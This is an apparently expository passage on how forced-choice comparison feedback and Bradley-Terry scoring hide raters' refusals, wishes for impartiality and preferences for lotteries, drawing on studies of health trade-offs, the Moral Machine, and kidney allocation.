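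The participants thought aloud as they answered both questions. In a group of 22, the time trade-off implied that the median participant considered saving 130 people with paraplegia equivalent to saving 100 healthy people. When the interviewers asked directly, the median answer was 100, and 91 per cent valued the two sets of lives equally. Only about a quarter of the time trade-off answers implied equal value.

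The most common reason, which 59 per cent of the group gave, was that the lives were equal. Two participants wanted to avoid prejudice. Several had said they would hate to live with paraplegia but did not think this made anyone less worth saving. One woman explained that the first question was about the illness and the second about people: "And as people, I value them equally."

Some of these answers do compare the options. A person who says that saving 100 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 people without it has given an exchange rate of one to one, which implies that saving 101 people with paraplegia is better than saving 100 without. She refuses, on principle, only to let the disability count, much like people who want a self-driving car to treat everyone alike.

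The objection also depended on what was at stake. A second group was asked to choose between saving healthy people from a deadly infection and preventing paraplegia in people with spinal injuries, and only 5 per cent mentioned equality or prejudice. A third group was asked to choose between curing severe shortness of breath and curing moderate leg pain, and 15 per cent mentioned equality or prejudice. People seem to object less to ranking conditions than to ranking the people who have them, though each group had only about 20 participants, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

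Some participants rejected the exercise, and the analysis treated them in different ways. Two of the 75 people interviewed protested against the questions, and Damschroder and colleagues left them out. One had called the person trade-off "disgusting" and likened it to asking which child you love more. In the group that compared shortness of breath with leg pain, two others would not choose whom to treat, and the analysis took this to imply that the two cures had equal value. Roughly a quarter of the same group held that everyone with shortness of breath should come before anyone with leg pain. This appears in the results as an infinite number, meaning that no number of patients with leg pain would be enough to change the priority. Treating a refusal to choose as equal value is the most misleading of these approaches, because someone who will not choose between two groups has not said that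 they matter equally.

A larger trial tested whether people refuse because they resent having to ration care. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *Refusals to Make Trade-Offs*, asked half of 1,754 people which of two treatment programmes they would fund. The other half learned that both groups of patients had received treatment and said which had benefited more. The funding question provoked more outrage, and outraged people were more likely to refuse a trade-off. Yet the odds of refusing were nearly six times as high for the benefit question. At those odds, if 10 per cent had refused the funding question, about 40 per cent, not 60, would have refused the benefit question.

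Raters who give comparison feedback usually say which response is better and do not decide what anyone will receive, so their task is closer to the question that people refused more often. People may accept a trade-off between two groups when they have to fund a programme, but see no need for one when they only judge benefits. However, people who rated their own number skills as low, or who found the survey easy, were also more likely to refuse, so some refusals may reflect confusion or lack of effort rather than principle.

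### What the vote records

Suppose a rater has to choose between Johnny's life and $1,000,000 for the hospital. She chooses Johnny's life without hesitation. Her vote correctly records that choice, but not that she would have made it however large the sum.

A simple model shows how her refusal gets lost. Suppose an option scores 10 points for each life saved plus 1 point for each million dollars. The gap between Johnny and $1,000,000 is then 9 points, and Bradley-Terry predicts that Johnny will win more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which fits her votes very well. But at $20 million the money leads by 10 points, and the model predicts just as strongly that the money will win. Raising the value of a life only raises the amount at which this happens. Setting the value of money to zero would prevent it, but would contradict her votes for giving the hospital more money when no life is at stake.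 A more flexible model could let the value of money level off below that of a life, but votes about sums up to $1,000,000 would give no evidence that it should.

Pooling votes also hides the objection. If researchers average the amounts that people would pay to save a forest, one person who answers "any amount" makes the average infinite, which Baron and Leshner see as a serious problem for public decisions. In a pool of votes, the same person counts once. If 90 raters would cut down the forest for the sum on offer and 10 would not do it for any sum, the result is 90 to 10, the same as if the 10 had wanted a little more money. This stops a few people from dictating the outcome but removes any sign that they rejected the exchange.

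The recorded winner may also be spurious when the options are people. One participant in Damschroder and colleagues' interviews said that choosing between healthy patients and patients with paraplegia made her feel "like a bad person". She first leaned towards the healthy patients, then compared this to choosing by race or sex and decided the two groups were the same. A form with only two options would probably have recorded her first lean as a preference for saving people without disabilities.

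A rater may also not realise at first what she is comparing. In a later experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants played insurance agents and set a price for insuring a home in a neighbourhood with a high risk of fire. Some then learned that most people in the high-risk neighbourhoods were Black, and had a chance to change the price. Of the 52 participants with liberal views on race, 27 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives.

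## Refusing to rank people by age, sex or status

The participants who played insurance agents set their prices before they learned that race was involved. In the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, players can see from the start whom they are choosing between. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The player clicks on the outcome she prefers and has no other way to answer.

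A session of the Moral Machine game has 13 scenarios. Twelve of them test sex, age, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against pets, with two scenarios for each. According to the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in a scenario about sex, every woman on one side has a male counterpart on the other, so two female doctors might face two male doctors. The game also randomly varies which group is in the car's path, whether each group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

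Players spared women 12 percentage points more often than men. In every scenario about sex, players spare one side and kill the other, so they spared women 56% of the time and men 44%. The gap was 35 points in favor of executives over homeless people, 49 for younger people over older ones, and 51 for larger groups over smaller ones. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that cars should never distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues did not think that governments had to follow the players, but they warned of a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

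### Adding a third answer

A player who thinks cars should ignore sex has no way to tell the researchers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran three studies to find out what people would choose if they had that option.

In the first study, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature of the people at risk. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two answers to each question, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. On the question about sex, 87.7 per cent of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

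Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, report more of the figures from this study:

| Question | Saved the first group, two answers | Saved the first group, three answers | Chose equal treatment, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | at most 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% |

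"Treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some people may have chosen it because it sounded harmless. The second study, with 843 Americans, therefore reworded this answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it: 92.6 per cent for sex, 88.8 per cent for fitness, 84.7 per cent for status and 61.1 per cent for age. The law was the exception, as 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obey it over people who break it. More participants may have been willing to consider this difference because crossing illegally is something people do, unlike being old or female.

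In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. This was also a forced choice, but people could use it to object to the use of personal features because they were choosing between policies instead of victims.

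However, the second car considered all the personal features together, so a person who wanted to save children but not to favour executives had to accept or reject them all. In the second study, 38.8 per cent had wanted cars to save the young. If the two samples held similar views, more than a quarter of people would save the young when asked about age alone, yet prefer a car that ignores age to one that considers age, sex and status.

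### What the forced answers hid

The formula for forced answers implies that between 87 and 90 per cent of the people who wanted equal treatment leaned towards saving women when they had to choose. Since 97.9 per cent wanted equal treatment, at most 2.1 per cent preferred to save women. If nobody did, the share is 0.877/0.979, or 90 per cent. If all 2.1 per cent did, it is (0.877 − 0.021)/0.979, or 87 per cent.

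This assumes that the two groups held similar views. Random assignment makes that likely, but Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether an equal option had been available. The exclusions could have made the groups slightly different, but only a very large difference would bring the lean near one half.

The forced votes give a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(87.7/12.3), or about 1.96, in favour of women. If each "equal" answer in the free votes counts as half a win for each side, women get at most 51.05 per cent of those votes and the gap is at most 0.04.

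People who think that sex should not count want it left out of the calculation altogether, and even the smaller gap leaves it in. A car that always spares whoever has the higher score will spare the woman whenever nothing else differs, whether the gap is 0.04 or 1.96. A smaller gap only makes it easier for other features to outweigh sex.

For age, the same arithmetic gives a lean of 96 per cent towards children. The gap falls from 3.20 with forced votes to 0.44 with half-vote coding. A preference for children remains because 22.2 per cent of participants freely chose them and only 0.5 per cent chose the elderly. If a developer dropped the "equal" answers, the gap would rise to 3.79, which would treat the view of fewer than a quarter of participants as if it were everyone's.

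A preference of nearly nine to one for sparing women is too large to come from random choices. Many people probably feel that a woman should be spared but still don't want a car to act on that feeling. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made players choose between Black and white people. The totals might show a racial bias, but they would not show that anyone wants cars to act on it.

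### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that players had no explicit way to ask for equality and that the way a question is asked can change the result. They also find weaknesses in the new studies.

Their first objection is to the wording. The third answer in study 1 drops the word "kill", although it could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Study 2 used wording somewhere between these two, which reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

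The change in wording is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, especially for age, where the share fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. It casts much less doubt on the result for sex, where the share fell by only about five points. The wording may not explain the whole change, because study 1 used samples chosen to resemble the British and American populations, while study 2 recruited Americans through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

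Awad and colleagues also point out that players could ignore sex. Every scenario in the game involves at least two features, so a player who objects to choosing by sex can go by another one, for example by always keeping the car on course. The game randomly places either the women or the men in the car's path, so that player's votes would split evenly between the sexes. If millions of players had done this, sex would have shown no effect.

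The results partly support this. Players split 56 to 44 in favour of women, compared with 88 to 12 in Bigman and Gray's forced group. If players shared the views of the people in study 1, the formula gives a lean towards women of only 55 to 57 per cent among those who wanted equal treatment. The players and the questions differed in other ways, but having a second feature to choose by may well have removed most of the lean. It did not do so for status, where players also had a second feature but still favoured executives over homeless people by 35 points.

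The strongest evidence in the reply comes from an unpublished part of the game. After 13 decisions, players could agree to help the researchers understand their choices. Those who agreed saw a slider for each of nine features. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and players could move it to the middle to show that they wanted equal treatment.

Among 585,531 users, the preferences for the young, for larger groups, for humans over pets and for people crossing legally remained strong. For sex and fitness, the most common slider position was equality. The two methods clearly differed only on status, where players had favoured executives in the scenarios but put the slider in the middle. Awad and colleagues suggest that choices in the scenarios reflected an implicit bias that the same people would probably not want a car to act on.

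The two teams agree more about sex than they seem to. Both found that equality was the most common answer when people could choose it. The remaining dispute is mainly about age, where the sliders are weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of people who used them.

Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference based on her own forced choices, so a player who left it alone confirmed those choices by default. More than 99 per cent of players moved at least one slider, but about two thirds left the least-adjusted slider where it was (190,862 people moved it). Paulo and colleagues suggest that players may also have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved. This partly addresses the problem, but a player who moved a slider only slightly still ended up close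 to its starting point.

It is also unclear what players thought the sliders meant. According to the reply, users showed how important each feature should be. But the original article says players edited a summary of their decisions to report the "self-perceived importance" of each feature in those decisions. A player who had saved the children might truthfully report that age had mattered to her and still want cars to ignore it.

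The users had also chosen to visit the site and then agreed to answer more questions. Bigman and Gray's main samples were more representative, but only of two Western countries. In the Moral Machine, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for people of high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. The share of people who object to such rankings may vary as much between countries.

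### What "equally" can mean

Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and can avoid hitting her only by swerving into a man. It stays on course and kills her, as it would have killed a man in her place. Her sex made no difference, but it is debatable whether the two were treated equally, because she had no chance of surviving and he was never in danger.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) think "equality" is the wrong word for what people want here. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, they prefer "impartiality", which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A decision is impartial with respect to sex if sex has no influence on it. By this standard the car acted impartially, even though it did not give the two people equal chances.

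Impartiality rules out certain reasons but doesn't settle whom the car should hit, so the car needs a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between left and right, or saving as many people as possible. These rules can lead to very different results. Suppose a mother and her child are both in the car's path. Swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother. Staying on course kills both, and so might a random choice among all three options. To avoid a needless death without considering age, the car would have to combine two rules by limiting itself to the options that kill one person and then choosing between them at random.

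The ambiguity could also explain an odd result in Bigman and Gray's first study, where 39.7 per cent wanted "equal" treatment when the choice was between saving more lives and saving fewer. They probably didn't want to toss a coin between one person and five. When people were forced to choose, 99.6 per cent saved the larger group, which must include nearly everyone who would have asked for equal treatment. Some of them may have meant that every life counts the same, which is a common reason for saving more lives. After the rewording, only 17.9 per cent chose the equal option.

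Paulo and colleagues then tested three of the possible rules on 102 people. Each participant answered nine questions, one for each combination of three pairs of victims and three versions of the third, impartial answer. In one version, for example, cars would alternate between killing a doctor and killing a homeless person. Across the three rules, people chose the impartial answer 89.5 per cent of the time when the victims differed in sex, 73.5 per cent when they differed in status and 41.2 per cent when they differed in age. They chose it more often when it meant staying on course (76.1 per cent) than when it meant choosing at random (67.0 per cent) or alternating (61.1 per cent).

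As the third answer became more explicit about killing, its share fell from 77.3 to 61.1 and then to 41.2 per cent for age, but only from 97.9 to 92.6 and then to 89.5 per cent for sex. The sample is small and the studies differ in more than their wording. Still, the refusal to rank people by sex looks firm, while whether most people refuse to rank by age seems to depend on the alternative they are offered.

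The popularity of staying on course is harder to reconcile with the Moral Machine results. Players could have kept the car on course every time, but they chose that outcome only 6 percentage points more often than swerving. Other differences, such as the number of victims, may have mattered more to them in many scenarios.

### A priority that single choices cannot show

Whether a car alternates, or treats people equally in some other way, depends on what it does across many crashes, not in any single one. Flanigan and Si show that a person's votes can therefore fail to reflect her wish for equal treatment.

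Suppose three patients need a kidney. Ruth and Mark differ only in sex and have identical medical records, while Omar's record is different. A rule has to decide between Ruth and Omar, and separately between Mark and Omar. It treats Ruth and Mark equally if it ranks both above Omar or both below him.

Suppose a rater who cares only about equal treatment has to choose between Ruth and Omar. She should choose Ruth if the rule ranks Mark above Omar in the other decision, and Omar if it ranks Omar above Mark, but she can't tell from the question which it does. Of the four possible rules for the two decisions, two give her a reason to choose Ruth and two give her an equally strong reason to choose Omar.

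Flanigan and Si assume that she combines these reasons into one figure for each patient, for example by averaging over all four rules. As long as she gives no rule special treatment, Ruth and Omar get the same figure. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two figures, which is zero. If she also has other priorities, her votes follow those, and her wish for equal treatment at most makes the votes look noisier.

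The same cancelling explains why the votes of the egalitarian rater who slightly favours her family show only her family loyalty. Suppose there are two items to divide between a relative and a stranger. Equality has a weight of 0.9, and its score is 1 if each person gets an item and 0 otherwise. Family has a weight of 0.1, and its score is the share of items that go to the relative.

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
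|---|---|---|---|
| One item each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher asks her who should get the first item. Giving it to the relative raises the equality score by 1 if the second item goes to the stranger, and lowers it by 1 if the second also goes to the relative. These effects average to zero. Family loyalty favours the relative by 0.5 in both cases, or 0.05 after weighting. The same is true for the second item, so her votes lean towards the relative both times.

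A learner that treats each decision as independent of the others therefore gives both items to the relative, which by the rater's own values is 0.85 worse than the best rule. The worst rule, giving both to the stranger, loses 0.95. (Flanigan and Si's main text implies 0.90 for the worst rule, but the calculation in their appendix gives 0.95.) The more egalitarian the rater is, the worse the mistake becomes. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the learned rule loses 0.985 and the worst rule loses 0.995.

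Designing the learner to assume that she has an egalitarian side would not help. She favours the relative by 0.05, while someone who cares only about family would favour the relative by 0.5. If that person answered with ten times as much noise, that person would vote for the relative as often as she does. Flanigan and Si prove that when the noise level is unknown, the votes fit any weight on equality from zero to just under one. If the noise level were known, the learner could detect that her preferences looked unusually weak, but not that equality was the reason.

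Bigman and Gray's result has much the same structure. Most people wanted cars to ignore sex, and many were also somewhat inclined to save women. When they had to choose between a man and a woman, wanting to ignore sex gave them no reason to pick either, so they followed their inclination to save the woman. A system trained on those choices would learn to spare women every time.

Sometimes a priority of this kind does affect a rater's answers, and the learning algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose 55 per cent of the patients waiting for a kidney are women, and a rater wants women to get 55 per cent of the kidneys. There are two kidneys, each with one woman and one man as candidates. The rater comes closest to her target by giving one kidney to a woman and the other to a man. Flanigan and Si measure the shortfall by squaring each sex's distance from its target share and adding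 the two results. The shortfall is 0.005 if each sex gets one kidney, 0.405 if both go to women and 0.605 if both go to men.

Giving the first kidney to a woman improves the outcome by 0.60 if the second goes to a man and worsens it by 0.40 if the second goes to a woman. Averaged over the two cases, choosing a woman is better by 0.10, and the same holds for the second kidney. The learner therefore gives both kidneys to women, although the rater only wants women to receive a proportional share.

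The exact cancelling in these deliberately small examples depends on their symmetry. For egalitarianism with three or more recipients, Flanigan and Si prove a weaker general result, that which choice best promotes equality in any single comparison depends on the decisions elsewhere. Egalitarian concerns need not cancel completely. Real raters may also have beliefs about those other decisions. Someone who thinks that hospitals already neglect women might choose Ruth to restore the balance, and the learner would probably interpret that concern for equality as a preference for women.

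Letting the rater abstain might not solve the problem. The proof covers only forced choices, but the same model suggests what might happen if she could decline. If she averages over the possible rules, equal treatment gives her no reason to favor either patient, and she looks indifferent. If she instead considers the strongest reason for favoring each patient, both reasons are strong, and she looks conflicted. Her answer would not reveal in either case that she wants the two patients treated alike.

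Researchers can learn more by asking about several decisions at once. An egalitarian rater can easily say what she wants when asked whether her relative should get both items or each person should get one, even though the question has only two answers. Bigman and Gray did something similar in their third study, which compared two cars. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in their own words how a rule should behave, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

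Turning words into formulas can go wrong. "Treat men and women equally," for example, could mean that the car must ignore sex, that each person must have the same chance of being spared, or that men and women must die in equal numbers over time. The first reading allows the car to stay on course and hit the woman in its path. The second requires drawing lots. Under the third, her fate depends on how many men and women died in earlier crashes.

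## Preferring to let chance decide

A rater with a lottery preference would rather draw lots to decide who receives a kidney than have anyone pick the patient. This preference conflicts with a basic rule of standard decision theory and, for the same reason, with the scores that developers fit to comparison feedback.

### The case for a coin

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that society should judge policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that a fair draw could then never make society better off. Segal explains the objection in *Randomization and Fairness* with one kidney and two patients. Whoever gets the kidney has a utility of 1, and the other has 0, so the sum is 1 whichever patient gets it. If a coin decides, each patient has an expected utility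 of one half, and the sum is still 1, so Harsanyi's rule ranks all three policies equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both patients a "fair shake".

*Fairness and risk attitudes* explains the difficulty by comparing two policies, one that follows the coin and one that always gives the kidney to the first patient. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands tails, the coin policy gives it to the second patient instead. When the two patients matter equally, that outcome is no better than giving it to the first, so the coin policy never leads to a better result. Anyone who still prefers it must care about something besides who ends up with the kidney.

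Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that our description of the outcomes leaves out too much. Getting a kidney after a fair draw and getting it as the favourite could count as different outcomes, and then preferring the first would not be odd. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that this is possible but leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do it without contradiction.

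Mark Machina later gave a more everyday version, in which a parent has one indivisible item for two children and would strictly prefer tossing a coin to simply giving it to either child. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak forms of this concern for fairness conflict with the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if two options are equally good, a coin flip between them is no better than either.

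### Why a score has no place for the coin

The same clash appears when a learner gives each option a score. Suppose a coin picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its expected score is

$$p\,s_A + (1-p)\,s_B$$

This is an average, so it can't exceed the higher of the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a fair coin scores 1.5, which is less than A. If both score 2, the coin also scores 2. The parent prefers the coin to both A and B, so no scores for A and B can represent that preference.

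A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores predicts that votes will split 50-50, but that doesn't mean people would prefer to let chance decide. A system that picks the highest-scoring option doesn't have to randomise when two scores are equal, and could pick whichever patient comes first on the list every time. Language models are usually trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which preserves the relative odds of two responses when their scores are equal. A model that initially recommended the first patient nine times as often as the second would keep choosing at random with those odds, even though nobody chose them.

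The solution is to treat the coin flip as a third option with its own score. Suppose A and B each score 2 and "let a coin decide" scores 2.5. If we extend the Bradley-Terry formula to three options, a rater would pick the coin about 45 per cent of the time and each patient about 27 per cent. But we can't infer the coin's score from the scores of A and B. If raters can choose only A or B, every possible score for the coin fits their votes equally well, so someone has to offer them the coin and record when they choose it.

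### When the claims differ

The main objection to tossing a coin is that it ignores real differences. This hardly matters for two patients with the same prospects, but some philosophers would toss a coin even when the two sides are far from equal. In his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek imagined being able to save either one person or five others. If he had no special reason to care more about either side, he would flip a coin to give all six people an even chance. He thought this expressed equal concern for each of them. He also rejected adding up deaths, since each person loses only his or her own life.

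Choosing the five saves five people, while tossing a coin saves three on average. Sanders extends the objection to a choice between one person and ten billion, where Taurek's argument still implies tossing the coin. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his position leads to inconsistent choices. Giving each option a single score cannot represent his position. Someone who would toss a coin between one person and five would presumably also toss it if the five became six, yet would surely save all six rather than only five of them. The small-improvement test is designed to detect this pattern.

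A more moderate view is that the number of people saved matters, but so does giving everyone an even chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* considers a choice between saving a group of 1,000,000 people and saving another of 1,000,001. Tossing a coin, rather than saving the larger group, loses half a life on average but gives everyone an even chance. The value of that chance could outweigh such a small loss, but it would not outweigh the two lives lost on average in Taurek's case of one against five, unless one thinks the chance is worth a great deal.

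*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarises John Broome's theory of fairness as requiring that people's claims to a good be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A kidney can't be divided that way, so Broome proposes a weighted lottery as a substitute. If one patient's claim is three times as strong as the other's, she gets a 75 per cent chance and he gets 25 per cent, so her stronger claim improves her odds without guaranteeing her the kidney.

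Fairness in Broome's sense is only one consideration among several. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved when all the candidates get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be fair to two patients with equal claims, but it would obviously be wrong. Broome's critics think he gives the lottery too large a role. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that a lottery's contribution to fairness should count only after we have made the outcome as fair as possible. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right odds.

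In comparison feedback, a rater who shares Broome's view might want odds of 75 to 25 in favor of the patient with the stronger claim. She might reject a "flip a coin" button because a fair coin ignores the stronger claim, and refuse to pick the patient with that claim because the other would then have no chance. If she has to choose one of them, she will probably choose the patient with the stronger claim, and a learner will infer that this patient should always get the kidney.

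### What people did with a coin button

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested how often people choose the coin when they can. They recruited Americans through Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks and showed them 15 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependent children. Whoever missed out on the kidney would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could pick a patient or "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. (An appendix gives the sizes as 60 and 59, but the vote totals fit only 62 and 60.)

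The majority patient in each pair is the one who received more votes. The free group cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for the others and 275 for the coin, so about 30 per cent of its answers were coin flips. The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for the others.

| Votes | Majority patient | Other patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
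| Free group, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Free group, each flip as two half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Neither way of handling the flips reproduces the forced result. Dropping them amounts to assuming that people who would have flipped divide between the patients as everyone else does, while half-vote coding amounts to assuming that they divide evenly. Their actual split seems to be somewhere between the two. If the groups were otherwise alike, the formula for forced answers implies that about 71 per cent of the people who would have flipped choose the majority patient when forced.

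McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions at the 1 per cent level. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because their test treats all the votes as independent even though each person cast 15.

By the same arithmetic, people who would rather have flipped a coin probably cast about 266 of the 900 forced votes, including about 77 of the 149 votes for the less popular patients. On this estimate, roughly half of those patients' apparent support came from people who would not have picked them freely. On one question, nobody in the free group chose the less popular patient and 25 people flipped, while nine people in the forced group chose that patient.

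The clearest example involves two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but that most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Only one of the 15 questions drew a majority of coin flips, so it is probably the one about these two patients. On that question, among people who were allowed to flip, 35 did so, 22 chose the majority patient and 5 chose the other. Among people who had to choose, 54 out of 60 chose the majority patient, which is far from a random choice.

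The forced votes give a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.20 for this question, compared with 0.56 if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each option. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that such forced data is biased against people who drink more than average. The appendix says the survey gave drinks per day, not per week, so the difference in drinking may have looked less trivial to participants than it does here.

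Forcing a choice did not change which patient won the majority on any of the 15 questions. McElfresh and colleagues use invented numbers to show how it could. Suppose X beats Y by ten votes to six when everyone must choose, but when people may abstain, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven people abstain. If each abstention counts as half a vote for each patient, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. This reversal requires six of the seven undecided people to pick X when forced. On the question with the most flips, undecided people did lean that strongly, but towards the patient who was already ahead.

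### Five models of a coin flip

People may press a coin button for many reasons besides wanting a lottery. McElfresh and colleagues turned some of these reasons into mathematical models. In each model, a person places a value on each patient and flips a coin under a particular condition:

- Small difference: the two values are too close.
- Large difference: the two values are too far apart.
- Both bad: neither patient's value reaches a threshold.
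- Both good: both patients' values exceed a threshold.
- No dominance: neither patient is better by a large enough margin on every feature.

The second condition seems backwards, and McElfresh and colleagues included it only for completeness. The small-difference condition is the closest to indifference, and the no-dominance condition is one way to describe conflict. People may also feel torn when both patients are good candidates.

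Each model assigns scores to three answers, $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the patients and $S_0$ for the coin. The chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

and the chances of picking A or B have the same form. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the patients' values and $\lambda$ is the person's threshold, two of the models are:

$$\text{Small difference: } S_A = u_A - u_B, \quad S_B = u_B - u_A, \quad S_0 = \lambda$$

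$$\text{Both bad: } S_A = u_A, \quad S_B = u_B, \quad S_0 = \lambda$$

Suppose the threshold is 1 and both patients have a value of 3. The small-difference model predicts a flip 58 per cent of the time, because it depends only on the difference, which is zero. The both-bad model predicts a flip only 6 per cent of the time, because both patients are well above the threshold. If both values fall to −1, the small-difference model still predicts 58 per cent, but the both-bad model predicts 79 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish these reasons from a single flip, but they can by seeing how a person responds to pairs at different levels.

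McElfresh and colleagues also modelled what happens when someone who wants to flip a coin has to choose a patient. With some probability she consults her preferences again until she settles on one, and otherwise she picks at random. The 71 per cent lean in the first study is about what we would expect if people consulted their preferences again a little more than half the time.

In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients with a coin button available, and another 132 judged the same pairs without it. Of the people with the button, 26 never used it. McElfresh and colleagues left them out and fitted the models to each remaining person separately, using 20 answers to set the weights and the other 20 to test the predictions. For comparison, they fitted a standard choice model of the Bradley-Terry type, a model that answers at random, and a small neural network.

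| Model | People it predicted best, coin allowed | People it predicted best, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| No dominance | 0 | 2 |
| Standard model | 5 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single model was best for everyone. The neural network was best for more people than any other model in both groups, but it doesn't explain why people hesitated. For the typical person with a coin button, it predicted worse than random guessing. Among the 70 people whom one of the five indecision models described best, only 29 fitted the usual assumption that people decline to choose when the options are nearly equal.

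But the differences in accuracy were small. For the typical person with a coin button, the both-good model gave a probability of about 44 per cent to each answer she actually gave, compared with 41 per cent for the standard model and 33 per cent for random guessing. The models had only 20 answers to learn from, so some people could easily be in the wrong row of the table.

Both models based on differences also did better than the standard model in the forced group. McElfresh and colleagues take this as support for the two models even where nobody could flip a coin, but the advantage may come from how the models are scaled. All the models limit the weights on patients' features to between −1 and 1. In the small-difference and large-difference models, the gap between $S_A$ and $S_B$ is twice the difference in value, so they can describe firmer preferences within the same limits. The both-bad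 model lacks this doubling and did no better than the standard model.

The fitted weights were similar across models and groups. People generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, whether or not they had a coin button. As in the first study, forcing a choice mostly preserved which features people favoured, but it hid how often they did not want those features to determine the choice.

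### Answers that change from day to day

If people who aren't given the option of a coin flip choose at random instead, they should sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Boerstler and colleagues, asked people to make the same choices between kidney patients in ten sessions. Participants changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found a choice close or difficult.

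If some answers were fair coin tosses and the rest never changed, any two sessions would disagree on half of the coin tosses. A change rate of 10 to 18 per cent would then mean that people tossed a coin for 20 to 36 per cent of their answers. The flip rate of 30 per cent in McElfresh and colleagues' first study falls inside this range, but the studies used different pairs, so the match may be a coincidence. People who break ties by habit would change their answers less often than people who toss a coin, so this method would miss many of them.

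People's answers can change for other reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people's kidney choices shifted because they came to use simpler rules, for example by considering fewer features. Other people's choices varied with no such pattern, perhaps because of their attention or the time of day. A shift to simpler rules could be a considered revision, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a wish for a lottery.

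Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) conducted the kidney allocation interviews that Flanigan and Si reviewed, and reported them in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Two of the three comparisons in the interviews came from the pairs that had produced unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study. The 20 participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

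The 12 to 8 split was over the familiar choice between a patient with a dependent who would gain ten years and a patient without one who would gain twenty. One person said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Another thought the advantages cancelled out, so they went by time on the waiting list and chose the other patient. Both votes look like preferences between the patients, but both people had used a tie-breaker.

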